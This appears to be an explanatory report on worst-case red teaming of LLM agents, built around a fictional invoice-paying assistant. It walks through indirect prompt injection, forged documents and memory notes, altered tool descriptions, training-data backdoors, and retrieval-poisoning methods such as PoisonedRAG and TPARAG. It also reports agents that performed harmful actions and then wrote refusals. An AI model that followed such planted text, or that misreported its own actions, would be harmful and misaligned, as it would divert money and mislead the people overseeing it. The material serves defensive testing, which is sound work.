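# Worst-case red teaming of LLM systems: testing with compromised documents, tool metadata, training data and user input

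## What an LLM system reads and who can change it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Companies usually combine an LLM with written instructions, a store of documents, software tools, a memory of earlier sessions and a set of permissions. The combination is called an LLM system. Red teaming means attacking such a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. A worst-case red team assumes that the attacker already controls some of the text or data the system takes in, and measures the resulting harm.

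Many people can add text to what an ordinary LLM system reads without logging in to it. For example, if an assistant read suppliers' documents and paid their invoices, any supplier could do this by sending a document.

### One request, step by step

An employee in the accounts department asks an LLM assistant to pay the office paper supplier's October invoice if the amount matches the contract. Before this message, the model receives system instructions, a text the assistant's developer wrote to open every conversation. Here the developer has told the model to pay only approved suppliers and to ask a manager about any sum above €5,000.

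The model has never seen the invoice or the contract, so the system searches the company's files for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual order of steps in such a system: system instructions, the user's task, retrieval, planning, and action through external tools.

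A tool is a program that the model can call by writing out its name and the values to feed it. The invoice assistant has one tool that looks up a supplier's record and another that transfers money. The model's only information about each tool is its metadata: the name, description, parameters and defaults. This metadata is also text in the model's input. According to *Define tools*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for Claude developers, Anthropic's interface builds one system prompt from the tool definitions followed by the developer's own instructions. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools work, and advises at least three or four sentences for each. Whoever writes the invoice assistant's tool descriptions is therefore adding text to the same system prompt as the company's own payment rules.

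After a tool runs, its output goes back into the model's input and the model produces the next step. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, acts on the output and feeds the results into the next prompt. The invoice assistant is an agent that looks up the supplier's record, compares the amounts, calls the payment tool and reports to the employee.

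An outside firm may well run the supplier-record tool, in which case the assistant probably reaches it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data sources. The protocol's maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The company may also have installed a skill, a packaged set of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for one kind of task, such as closing the books at the end of the month. The assistant also keeps a memory, so if it noted in September that the paper supplier had changed banks, that note may reappear in its input in October.

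All of this happens within seconds or minutes of the request, but the model's training took place much earlier. Its maker trained it on a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, and then on smaller sets of examples of good answers. The invoice company may also have fine-tuned the model, which means training it further, on its own past invoices.

### Who can write to each channel

Here, a channel is any route by which text or data reaches the model during use or training. The invoice assistant has eight channels.

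| Channel | In the invoice assistant | Who can write to it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Rules on approved suppliers and payment limits | The developer; the company's administrators | Before release and at each update |
| User message | The request to pay | The employee; anyone using the employee's account; the author of any text the employee pastes in | At each request |
| Retrieved documents | Invoices, contracts, emails | Suppliers; staff; anyone who can send mail to the accounts inbox | Any time before the search |
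| Tool metadata | Descriptions of the record and payment tools | The tool's maker; the operator of its server | At connection and at later updates |
| Skills | Instructions for the month-end accounts | The package's author; anyone who can edit it | At installation and at later updates |
| Tool outputs | A supplier's record | The tool's operator; whoever supplied the data it returns | During the request |
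| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions | The assistant, and through it the author of anything it has read | In any earlier session |
| Training data | Web text, example answers, past invoices | Web authors; data vendors; paid annotators; other models that generate examples | Months or years before the request |

The company has full control over only the first row. A supplier has no account on the system and no permission to make payments, yet the supplier's invoice is in the same input as the rules on who gets paid. If the assistant copies a detail from that invoice into its memory, the supplier has written to a second channel.

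A channel can also change after the company checks it. The specification of the Model Context Protocol allows a server to change the set of tools it offers, so the tools the model receives may differ from those the company vetted. It requires the receiving software to treat tool annotations, which are optional notes on how a tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. Training data can change too. Some publishers distribute a training set as a list of web addresses, and NIST points out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content before anyone downloads it.

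NIST sorts attackers by what they control. Query access lets them send messages to the model. Resource control lets them alter documents or web pages that the model reads at run time, and training data control lets them insert or modify training examples. Model control lets them change the model's parameters directly, for instance through a public fine-tuning service. A company that builds on somebody else's model also takes on this last risk, which none of the channels in the table cover.

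### Why the model has no firm line between instructions and data

Older software keeps commands and content apart. A database accepts a query with marked gaps, and the text a visitor types into a web form fills a gap, where the database engine will never execute it. Before programmers adopted this method, they pasted the visitor's text straight into the query, so an attacker could type database commands into a field meant for a name, an attack called SQL injection. The telephone network once had the same flaw because it carried control signals and voices on one line, and a caller could operate the switch by whistling the right tone. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), the flaw lasted until a redesign, standard from the 1980s, moved the control signals to a separate channel.

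An LLM system joins instructions, request, documents and tool outputs into one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes a likely next token from all of them together, with no separate channel for instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in December 2025 that "there is only ever 'next token'", and that prompt injection may therefore never have the kind of complete fix that SQL injection has.

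Developers use special tags to mark where the user's message begins and where a tool's output ends. They also train their models to give system instructions more weight than user messages, and to use tool output as information without obeying it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how much the tags affect the model's internal computation. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. In this conversation, the style of the text overrode its tag. Text in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct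 tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the entire conversation was tagged as user text.

Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose with the same measure, from 2% where the classifier showed the least confusion about roles to 70% where it showed the most. This suggests that an order hidden in an invoice is more dangerous when it sounds like it came from a manager.

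Whether better training could remove the weakness altogether is a separate matter, and Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it could not. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely beforehand. The observer's smallest possible error rate is

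½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of representations and 1 if the two distributions do not overlap at all. The error falls to zero only in the second case. At the model's entrance some overlap is certain, because a common word such as "pay" gets the same vector whoever wrote it. Deeper in the network, where each representation has taken up context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. They add that training covers a finite set of examples, while an attacker can encode the same content in unlimited ways.

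The result rules out a guarantee, but it does not estimate how often attacks succeed, and an imperfect model could still resist nearly all of them. It also does not cover designs that take the decision away from the model. If a separate program blocks every payment to an account that is not on the supplier register, no wording in an invoice can get past that check, though it can still lead the assistant to overpay a registered supplier. Labels and warnings inside the prompt are weaker. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates them as useful engineering practice that does not create "a hard security boundary".

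David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can talk into using its powers. An attacker could then do as much damage through the model as they could with direct access to its tools. He passes on a rule of thumb from a public exchange between two programmers that while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. This rule is awkward for the invoice assistant, whose purpose is to read a supplier's document and then do something the supplier could never do alone. Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, was still calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

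### What the attacks are called and how testers count them

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions. It is direct if the user types it, as when an employee words a request so that the assistant ignores the €5,000 limit. It is indirect if it arrives in content that the model reads, as when a supplier hides a line in an invoice that sends the payment to another account. NIST notes that a third party mounts the indirect attack, and that the user is often the victim.

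Poisoning means altering stored data to change a system's later behaviour. Someone who slips a forged contract with false bank details into the company's files has poisoned the document store. The assistant can then compare the invoice with the contract, exactly as its developer intended, and pay the attacker. The forgery need not contain any instruction, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands would find none.

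A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when a certain trigger is present. An assistant with a backdoor might handle invoices correctly unless they carry a particular reference code, in which case it approves them for any amount. Ordinary testing is unlikely to include that code by chance. A section below covers experiments with poisoned training data.

To red-team the assistant, the company could ask testers to send forged invoices to a copy of it connected to a dummy bank. The testers would report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. If 12 of 100 forged invoices lead to a payment, the ASR is 12%. Ye and colleagues ran 100 attacks on an agent and counted an attack as successful if the agent uploaded a secret file to a remote server. With a standard injection, the ASR was between 0 and 2% for most of the models they tested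 and 26% for gpt-oss-20b.

An ASR means little without its unit. If the 100 forged invoices were ten attempts at each of ten schemes, and the 12 payments fell across seven of the schemes, the ASR is 12% per attempt but 70% per scheme with ten attempts allowed. The per-scheme rate matters more when a thief can send invoices every week.

### How the concern arose

Red teams began in military exercises. In the early 1960s the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US armed forces in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. Computer security specialists later adopted the idea. Their red teams break into a client's network under agreed rules and report how they got in.

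The weakness in language models became public in 2022. In May, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported it to OpenAI as "command injection". In September, the programmer Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model, was told to translate a sentence but followed an order inside it instead. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, gave the attack the name still used today, by analogy with SQL injection, because developers were building prompts in the same careless way, by joining pieces of text. Days later, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that replied to posts about remote work, and users soon got it to threaten the president. Willison at first hoped for an interface with separate slots for instructions and data, as in a parameterized database query. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult,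 if not impossible, with the existing design of language models.

In those early cases, the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) examined attacks on innocent users through material the model retrieves. The paper named this indirect prompt injection and tested it on two products then in use, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. The researchers put instructions in a part of the page that readers do not see, and Bing Chat followed them. In one session, it persuaded a user posing as a journalist to give a name. Bing Chat blocked some requests when a user typed them but not when they came from the page. The researchers stored the pages on their own computers rather than the public web, so they did not test whether Bing's search would have found a hostile page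 unaided.

The other product was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. Instructions hidden in a software package could influence its suggestions, but the effect depended heavily on the surrounding code and weakened considerably in larger projects. For email and memory, Greshake and colleagues built mock applications around GPT-4. In one, a hostile email caused the assistant to forward the same text to everyone in the user's address book. In another, the assistant saved part of the attack in its notes. After the researchers reset it, it behaved normally until the user asked about the previous conversation. It then read the note, and the attacker regained control. All of these demonstrations were qualitative, so they established that the routes existed but did not measure how often an attacker who used them would succeed.

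## How a worst-case test is specified and how it differs from a prompt injection test

Before measuring how often an attack succeeds, a tester has to specify which text the attacker can write, how many tries the attacker gets, and what counts as harm. A scenario is a written description of these conditions.

### The fields of a scenario

The six fields below are a synthesis of published threat models and not an official standard.

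The first is the benign task, the ordinary job the system is doing when the attack occurs. For the invoice assistant, this is paying the October invoice. If the test had no benign task, an assistant that never made any payments would get the highest score.

The scenario then names the compromised channels, and the testers treat every other channel as honest. They do not ask how likely the compromise is. In rough terms,

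expected loss = P(compromise) × P(harm, given the compromise) × size of the loss,

and a worst-case test measures only the middle factor. Someone else has to estimate the other two.

Attackers with access to the same channel can still differ in what they can read and write, and when. *Stop Fixating on Prompts* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can read an agent's memory store and add a few entries, but who cannot access the model and does not alter the user's message. Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), ranges from white-box attackers, who know everything, including the model's parameters, to black-box attackers, who know very little. The scenario also specifies when the attacker acts, because a forged contract is useless if it is added to the files after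 the assistant has searched them.

The budget limits the number of attempts, and sometimes the number of documents, the money or the computing time. It should also specify whether the attacker sees the result of each attempt before making the next.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four broad kinds of harmful goal: disrupting a service, making it produce what the attacker wants, extracting private information, and getting around restrictions on its use. A scenario needs a much narrower goal, such as a payment to an account the supplier does not own.

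The last field is the check that decides whether the harm occurred. It should look at what the system did, because an agent's own account can mislead. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated more than 50 workplace services and checked their state after each attack. Agents built with two common toolkits, from OpenAI and Google, frequently carried out a harmful action and then wrote a refusal, so a tester who read only the reply would have recorded the attack as a failure.

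Testers also need rules for themselves. According to ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), the law firm's testers agree on test accounts, data boundaries, prohibited actions and stop conditions before they begin. In some tests, they don't specify how the agent should reach the goal, block the obvious route and watch what it tries next.

### How AgentDojo tests for prompt injection

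*AgentDojo* by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) is a widely used prompt injection test with four simulated environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. In one banking case, which is similar to the invoice assistant's job, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored as a text file, and the attacker wants the agent to send as much money as possible to another account.

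The simulated data contain placeholders where an outsider could plausibly have written something. AgentDojo records the tool calls that each user task requires, so the attack text can be placed where the agent will read it. The agent then calls tools and reads their output. Afterwards, one program checks the agent's answer and the bank's records to determine whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker got the money. Debenedetti and colleagues chose fixed programs over an LLM judge because an injection that takes over the agent might take over the judge as well.

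The test pairs each user task with every attacker goal in the same environment. The bank environment had 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals, or 144 cases, and the four environments together had 629. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900. It also describes a useful control, which gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't do the task even then, a failed attack is a sign of inability rather than security.

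AgentDojo reports three figures:

- *benign utility*, the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks
- *utility under attack*, the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted
- *targeted ASR*, the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is met

The 2024 results are dated, but one of them bears on the access field of a scenario. Against GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, an attack that named neither the user nor the model succeeded in 45.8% of cases. Naming both correctly raised the rate only to 47.7%, while getting either name wrong cut it to about 23%. An attacker with enough read access to learn the names therefore gained little over one who left them out.

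AgentDojo remains in use. The US AI Safety Institute extended it for a joint exercise with its British counterpart, according to UK AISI's *AgentDojo* page. Newer tests are designed to make the ordinary tasks harder. *AgentDyn* (2026) compares nine defences, and *StepGuard* (2026), which uses both benchmarks, describes AgentDyn's tasks as longer and less predictable, with some helpful instructions from third parties. Those helpful instructions prevent an assistant from scoring well simply by ignoring every instruction in a document. A legitimate invoice may include an instruction to quote a reference number, and an assistant that ignored it would get the payment wrong.

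Chen and colleagues criticise AgentDojo for appending malicious instructions to tool outputs. This seems unfair, because AgentDojo is designed to place them inside emails and files. Their complaint that its attacks arrive only through tool outputs is more justified.

### The average and the worst case

An ASR over a fixed set of attacks is an average, while a worst-case test is meant to find a maximum. The argument below rests on elementary probability, not on a particular study.

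Let C be the compromised channels, B the budget, and A(C, B) the set of all attacks that C and B allow. An attack can be a whole strategy, in which the second attempt depends on how the first one went. Let p(a) be the probability that attack a causes the harm within the budget. It is a probability because models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same invoice may fail on Monday and work on Tuesday. For a fixed set of n attacks, the average is

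[p(a₁) + p(a₂) + … + p(aₙ)] / n,

while the worst-case quantity is

W(C, B) = max p(a), taken over every a in A(C, B).

Suppose testers try five designs of forged invoice, which succeed 0%, 0%, 2%, 3% and 60% of the time. The average is 13%. If they add twenty designs that never work, the average drops to 2.6%, although the assistant is just as vulnerable as before. An attacker who knows the fifth design will use it every time, so W is at least 60%.

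Debenedetti and colleagues moved from measuring the average towards measuring the maximum by trying four wordings of each injection and counting the injection as successful if any of them worked. This raised the success rate by about ten percentage points over the best single wording. However, four attacks are a tiny fraction of A(C, B). A 100-token note, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms.

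This is why a finite test gives only a lower bound. Every attack the testers try belongs to A(C, B), so the best of them cannot beat the maximum:

max p(aᵢ) ≤ W(C, B), for the tested attacks a₁ to aₙ.

The gap may be zero or very large, and testers cannot tell which from the test results alone. To bound W from above, they would have to try every attack or prove that none can work. Such a proof may be possible for a small program that checks payments against a register, but nobody has one for a language model. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that attackers with "more time, resourcing, or luck" could exploit, and that these evaluations measure a system only at one moment.

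Even the lower bound is uncertain, because testers estimate each p(a) from a limited number of runs. If an attack works in 12 of 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 6% to 20%. Picking the attack with the highest measured rate also biases the estimate upward. If twenty attacks each truly succeed 10% of the time and testers run each one ten times, there is about a 77% chance that at least one succeeds three times or more, and so appears to have a success rate of at least 30%. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the best attack on one set of runs and measuring its success rate again on new ones.

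A score of zero needs the same care, because an attack that fails in all of 100 runs may still have a true success rate of nearly 3%. If a supplier sent one such invoice every week for a year, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success could be as high as 79%. Real attempts are probably not independent, since the company may notice an odd invoice and an attack that fails once may always fail.

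The maximum, however, does not forecast everyday losses. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) describe a search that makes more attempts wherever earlier ones exposed a weakness. They caution that the resulting failure rates do not estimate how often failures occur in deployment. Forecasting next year's losses from invoice fraud requires data on how often fraudsters try and what methods they use.

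### What a standard injection test leaves out

AgentDojo's basic design assumes that the user and the model are both honest, and that the attack is a hostile instruction in text a tool returns while the model works on the user's task. Worst-case scenarios relax each of these assumptions.

The hostile text may contain no instructions, as with the forged contract. Chen and colleagues give another example, where the attacker plants a forged email thread that seems to show the user approving a data transfer. The agent reads the thread, infers consent, retrieves confidential customer data and sends it out. Debenedetti and colleagues had already described a milder case, where the user asks for a hotel and the text of a hotel's listing leads the agent to recommend it. Isolating the agent's tools does not help in that case, because the agent uses only the tools the task requires.

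False content also changes what information testers need to detect harm. In AgentDojo's banking case, paying the bill and paying the attacker are separate actions, and a program can check for each. When the attacker has forged the contract, paying the invoice as asked is itself the harm, so testers need a copy of the genuine contract to detect it. Published terminology can obscure this difference because Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoned document stores as indirect prompt injection, whether or not the planted document contains an instruction.

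The success of an attack also depends on where its text is placed. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo's tasks, with an identical attack text either in a tool's output or in the same tool's description and everything else unchanged. Against GPT-5.4, the attack never succeeded from the tool output, but it succeeded in 18% to 41% of cases from the description, depending on the environment. Moving the text from the output to the description raised the success rate from 8.8% to 74.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and lowered it from 54.9% to 6.8% for GPT-4.1. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the model that looked safer in one test looked less safe in the other.

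Sakib and colleagues define a worst-surface risk, the larger of a model's two rates:

R = max(ASR in outputs, ASR in descriptions).

R exceeded the rate for tool outputs by a mean of 9.1 percentage points and a median of 1.4. The usual test gave a rate close to R for most of the models but far below it for two, and someone who ran only that test could not have told which two. R is also a lower bound on W, because it is a maximum over only two positions and mainly one family of attack texts.

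An injection test also uses a model that has already been trained, so it would catch a backdoor only by luck. To test for one, testers have to poison a training set, train a model on it and then attack that model. The attacker's budget is then the number of examples they may poison, and a single attempt may take days.

In AgentDojo the user is always the victim, but a company's own employees may use its assistant to steal. Chen and colleagues treat the malicious user as a separate threat model, in which the user makes the malicious request and may also plant material elsewhere. An employee has advantages over an outside supplier, such as seeing the assistant's replies and being able to reword a request until it works.

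Finally, the attacker may control several channels, none of which is enough alone. For example, a note in the assistant's memory that the paper supplier has changed banks has no effect until an invoice arrives with the new account number. This report covers experiments with such combinations later, with the simulated workplaces.

### What the threat lists supply

No tester has to invent channels and goals from nothing, because three public lists collect known threats.

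NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life cycle at which they occur. The 2025 edition is the latest final version. On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Hamin (2026), which is open for comment until 18 December. According to the NIST (2026) bulletin announcing it, the draft focuses on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them.

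OWASP, the software security foundation, published a top ten of risks for agents on 9 December 2025. Polygraf AI's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists them in short form as goal hijack, tool misuse, identity abuse, supply chain, code execution, memory poisoning, communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* gives the full title of the sixth, "Memory & Context Poisoning". Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes this category as including false knowledge planted in document stores or memory, so it covers the forged contract as well as hidden orders. An altered tool description would probably belong under supply chain.

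MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It doesn't cover which protections to buy, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* page. EC-Council, a training company, counts 170 techniques in 16 tactics, with 57 case studies. Zenity, a security company, contributed 14 techniques and sub-techniques aimed at agents, including poisoning an agent's context. The most useful feature for a tester may be the maturity label that MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red team exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. A team with a week for testing could start with the realized techniques, though the worst attack on its own system may well be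 one that is so far only feasible.

The lists grow quickly, so a test plan copied from last year's version is out of date. ATLAS had 33 case studies in October 2025, and MITRE (2026) reported in May that a single project had contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques.

They also leave most of a scenario unspecified. For example, "Memory and context poisoning" does not specify whether the attacker can write one note or a thousand, has one try or fifty, or needs to divert €10 or €10,000. Leaving these details out is reasonable because they depend on the company, but it means a company could cover all ten entries with one weak attack each and learn very little.

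### Six scenarios for the invoice assistant

The table fills in those blanks for the invoice assistant, using illustrative scenarios and numbers. In each scenario, a copy of the assistant is connected to a dummy bank, and the benign task is to pay an invoice that matches its contract.

| Scenario | What the attacker writes, and when | What the attacker can see | Budget | Check for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
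| Order hidden in an invoice | One retrieved document, before the search | The supplier's own past invoices | 10 invoices | The bank shows a transfer to the attacker's account |
| Forged contract | One retrieved document with a false price and no instruction, before the search | The genuine contract | 5 documents | The payment exceeds the genuine contract price |
| Altered tool description | Metadata of the supplier-record tool, after the company has approved it | Every call to that tool | 20 versions | A marker from another supplier's contract appears in the tool server's log |
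| Poisoned fine-tuning data | 50 of 10,000 past invoices, months before the request | The format of the data, but not the finished model | 3 training runs | With a certain reference code, the assistant pays more than €5,000 and asks no manager; without the code, it asks |
| Dishonest employee | User messages, during the request | The assistant's replies | 200 messages | Payments on one invoice add up to more than €5,000 with no manager's approval |
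| False note and matching invoice | An email in September that puts a note into memory; an invoice in October | Replies to the attacker's own emails | 5 pairs | The bank shows a transfer to an account the supplier does not own |

Only the instruction hidden in an invoice is a standard injection test. In the other tests, much of the testers' work is designing the check. The dishonest employee might split a €12,000 invoice into three payments of €4,000, each below the limit, so the check adds up all payments on an invoice. For the poisoned training data, the testers need runs with and without the reference code. If the assistant overpays in both, it is making ordinary mistakes, and there is no evidence of a backdoor.

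The testers should also run the attack with only the false note and with only the matching invoice. If the attack succeeds with only the invoice, the attacker doesn't need the note, and a finding that mentions both would make the attack sound harder than it is.

### The smallest compromise that causes harm

A developer might object that these scenarios are unfair because any system will fail if an attacker controls its documents, tools, memory and training data, and that testers therefore learn nothing from the failure.

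If the attacker runs the server behind the payment tool, they can steal the money whatever the model does, so it would be unreasonable to blame the model. A fair test measures what the attacker gains from the assistant beyond what the compromised channel already gives them.

The objection is not true of every system, though. A separate check against the supplier register would stop a transfer to a new account even if an attacker wrote every word the model reads, as long as the assistant cannot change the register. Vassilev and colleagues similarly suggest designing systems on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious actors will produce malicious output. Compromising every text channel at once is the right test for a system with such a control, because it checks whether the control is independent of the model.

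For harms that no outside control prevents, a better reply is to report the smallest compromise that causes them. Under the rule proposed here, which is not established practice, testers start with single channels and the least access that makes sense, and add more only where they find no harm. They report each set of channels that causes the harm more often than an agreed threshold but no longer does so if any one channel is removed. Reliability engineers do much the same when they look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of broken parts that make a machine fail.

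The worst-case quantity helps with the search. An attacker who gains a channel is free to leave it alone, so extra channels never lower the maximum:

W(C, B) ≤ W(C′, B), whenever C′ contains every channel in C.

Once testers find that a single compromised invoice can divert a payment, they can skip larger combinations that include invoices when testing for that harm. The smallest compromise they find is only an upper limit on what an attacker needs, because a cleverer attacker may need one channel for a theft that took the testers two.

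Compromising one channel can be harder than compromising two. An attacker needs only two emails to plant the false note and matching invoice in two channels, but needs an administrator's password to rewrite the system instructions. A report should therefore give a rough estimate of the access, money, time and skill each compromise requires, and of the risk of getting caught. These estimates will mostly be guesses, and the testers should give their reasons. ZwillGen similarly asks for its reports to include what a realistic actor could achieve and which controls failed to prevent or detect it.

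For the invoice assistant, a finding in this form might read as follows. An outsider with no account on the system diverted a payment in 12 of 100 fresh runs, using one email in September and one invoice in October. The email alone and the invoice alone each failed in all 100 of its runs, so neither is likely to succeed more than about 3% of the time with the wording tested. The attack cost almost nothing, and the company would have noticed only when the real supplier complained.

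## Experiments with compromised documents and memory

A forged contract in the company's files does nothing until the invoice assistant's search brings it up. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call this the retrieval condition: the search must select the hostile text. Their generation condition is that the text must then lead the model to the answer the attacker wants. The same applies to actions such as payments. For a single hostile document,

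P(harm) = P(retrieved) × P(harm, given retrieval).

An attack that relies on document retrieval fails if the search doesn't return the document or if the document's content does no harm. For example, a convincing forgery that ranks 200th never reaches the model, and an honest page about paper prices is harmless even if the search returns it. Poisoned training documents, which a later section covers, don't need to be retrieved.

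### How a search picks a document

Many RAG systems search by meaning. An embedding model, a neural network trained for this purpose, turns each text into a list of numbers called a vector, and texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The system stores a vector for every document, computes another for the query, and returns the k documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

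sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

which runs from −1 to 1. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Those in the invented example below have two and a length of 1, so the similarity is simply q₁d₁ + q₂d₂. The query asks for the agreed price of paper, and its vector is (0.8, 0.6).

| Document | Vector | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Paper supplier's contract | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
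| Last year's paper invoice | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| Office lease | (0, 1) | 0.60 |
| Order to change a bank account | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 |
| The same order after a sentence about paper prices | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |

If k is 2, the assistant reads the contract and last year's invoice, so the order alone has no effect. With the extra sentence in front, the order ranks second and replaces last year's invoice.

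### PoisonedRAG and its 97%

Zou and colleagues built each hostile text from two parts, one per condition. For generation, they had GPT-4 write a passage of about 30 words that stated a false answer as fact. If a model that read only this passage did not repeat the answer, GPT-4 tried again. Two or three tries were usually enough. For retrieval, they put the target question in front of the passage to make the text closely resemble the question. Their attacker could not read the document collection or query the search system or the model under attack.

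Researchers chose 100 questions with short factual answers and planted five texts for each in a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. To work, a planted text had to both come up in the search and lead the model to the attacker's answer. Texts that only repeated the question always came up but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. A string optimised to force the answer out of the model never came up, and the attacker's answer appeared 2% of the time.

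The false passage without the question in front did much better. It succeeded for 69% of the questions on the same collection and for all the questions on HotpotQA, another collection, where the search returned it almost every time. A false statement about the right subject may therefore meet the retrieval condition without special effort.

The 97% also depends on a setting that favoured the attacker. The system read five passages per question and the attacker had planted five, so nearly everything the model read was false. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) reports a 58% success rate for the same method with one planted document and Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Zou and colleagues had reached 97% on that model with five documents. *ADMIT* (2025) also criticises earlier tests for letting hostile text dominate what the model reads. Its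 own attack on fact-checking systems still worked when at least half of the retrieved passages were genuine.

Real systems also process documents more than the PoisonedRAG experiments did. They split long documents into chunks before storing them, and some use a second model, called a reranker, to reorder the search results. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that existing attacks lost much of their effect under these conditions. *Confundo* (2026) warns that testing with such attacks could give a company "a false sense of security". Both papers then present attacks designed for chunked documents, so at least part of the drop occurred because the older attacks were not designed for chunking.

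### Documents that only state something false

The passages in PoisonedRAG contain false claims written in the tone of an encyclopedia. Like the forged contract, they contain no instructions, so a filter that looks for instructions won't detect them.

In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) trained a small model to read the user's query together with the retrieved text and flag instructions that conflict with the request. It caught 99.4% of the attacks in a test set generated the same way as its training data, and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the harmless texts. It caught only two of 300 PoisonedRAG passages, which contain falsehoods rather than instructions, and a keyword filter caught none. The model had caught 14.3% of these passages before the training, which suggests that learning to spot instructions made it worse at noticing falsehoods.

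Checking a passage's wording is unlikely to reveal that it is false. The false passages in *ADMIT* read much like genuine evidence, and *ADMIT* reports that the text-based detectors it evaluated could barely tell the two apart.

*Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG* (Li, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes TPARAG, an attack that starts from genuine passages and changes only some of the words. For the invoice assistant, this would be a copy of the real contract with a different unit price. The attacker's own small model first rewrites a passage so that it no longer supports the correct answer. A second program then finds words of the same type as that answer, such as dates if the answer is a date, and replaces some of them, up to a fifth of the passage. Among the versions that still resemble the query, the attack picks the one that makes the small model least likely to answer correctly. It repeats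 this for up to five rounds.

Li and colleagues tested it on GPT-4o with 100 questions from each of three sets. The table gives the share of correct answers. The last column covers four attacker models, none of which had access to the search system's internals.

| Question set | No documents | Honest documents | Documents under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 82% | 45–68% |
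| TriviaQA | 94% | 97% | 56–78% |
| PopQA | 70% | 92% | 7–48% |

In 11 of the 12 combinations, GPT-4o did worse with the altered collection than with no documents. These figures count any wrong answer as damage, whereas PoisonedRAG succeeded only if the model gave one particular wrong answer, so the two attacks' results are not directly comparable.

Li and colleagues also report a success rate for the generation step, but they measure it on the attacker's own model. With one attacker model, the rate was 99.6% on Natural Questions, yet GPT-4o answered 68% of those questions correctly. A tester who wants to know whether the invoice assistant would overpay has to run the attack on the assistant itself.

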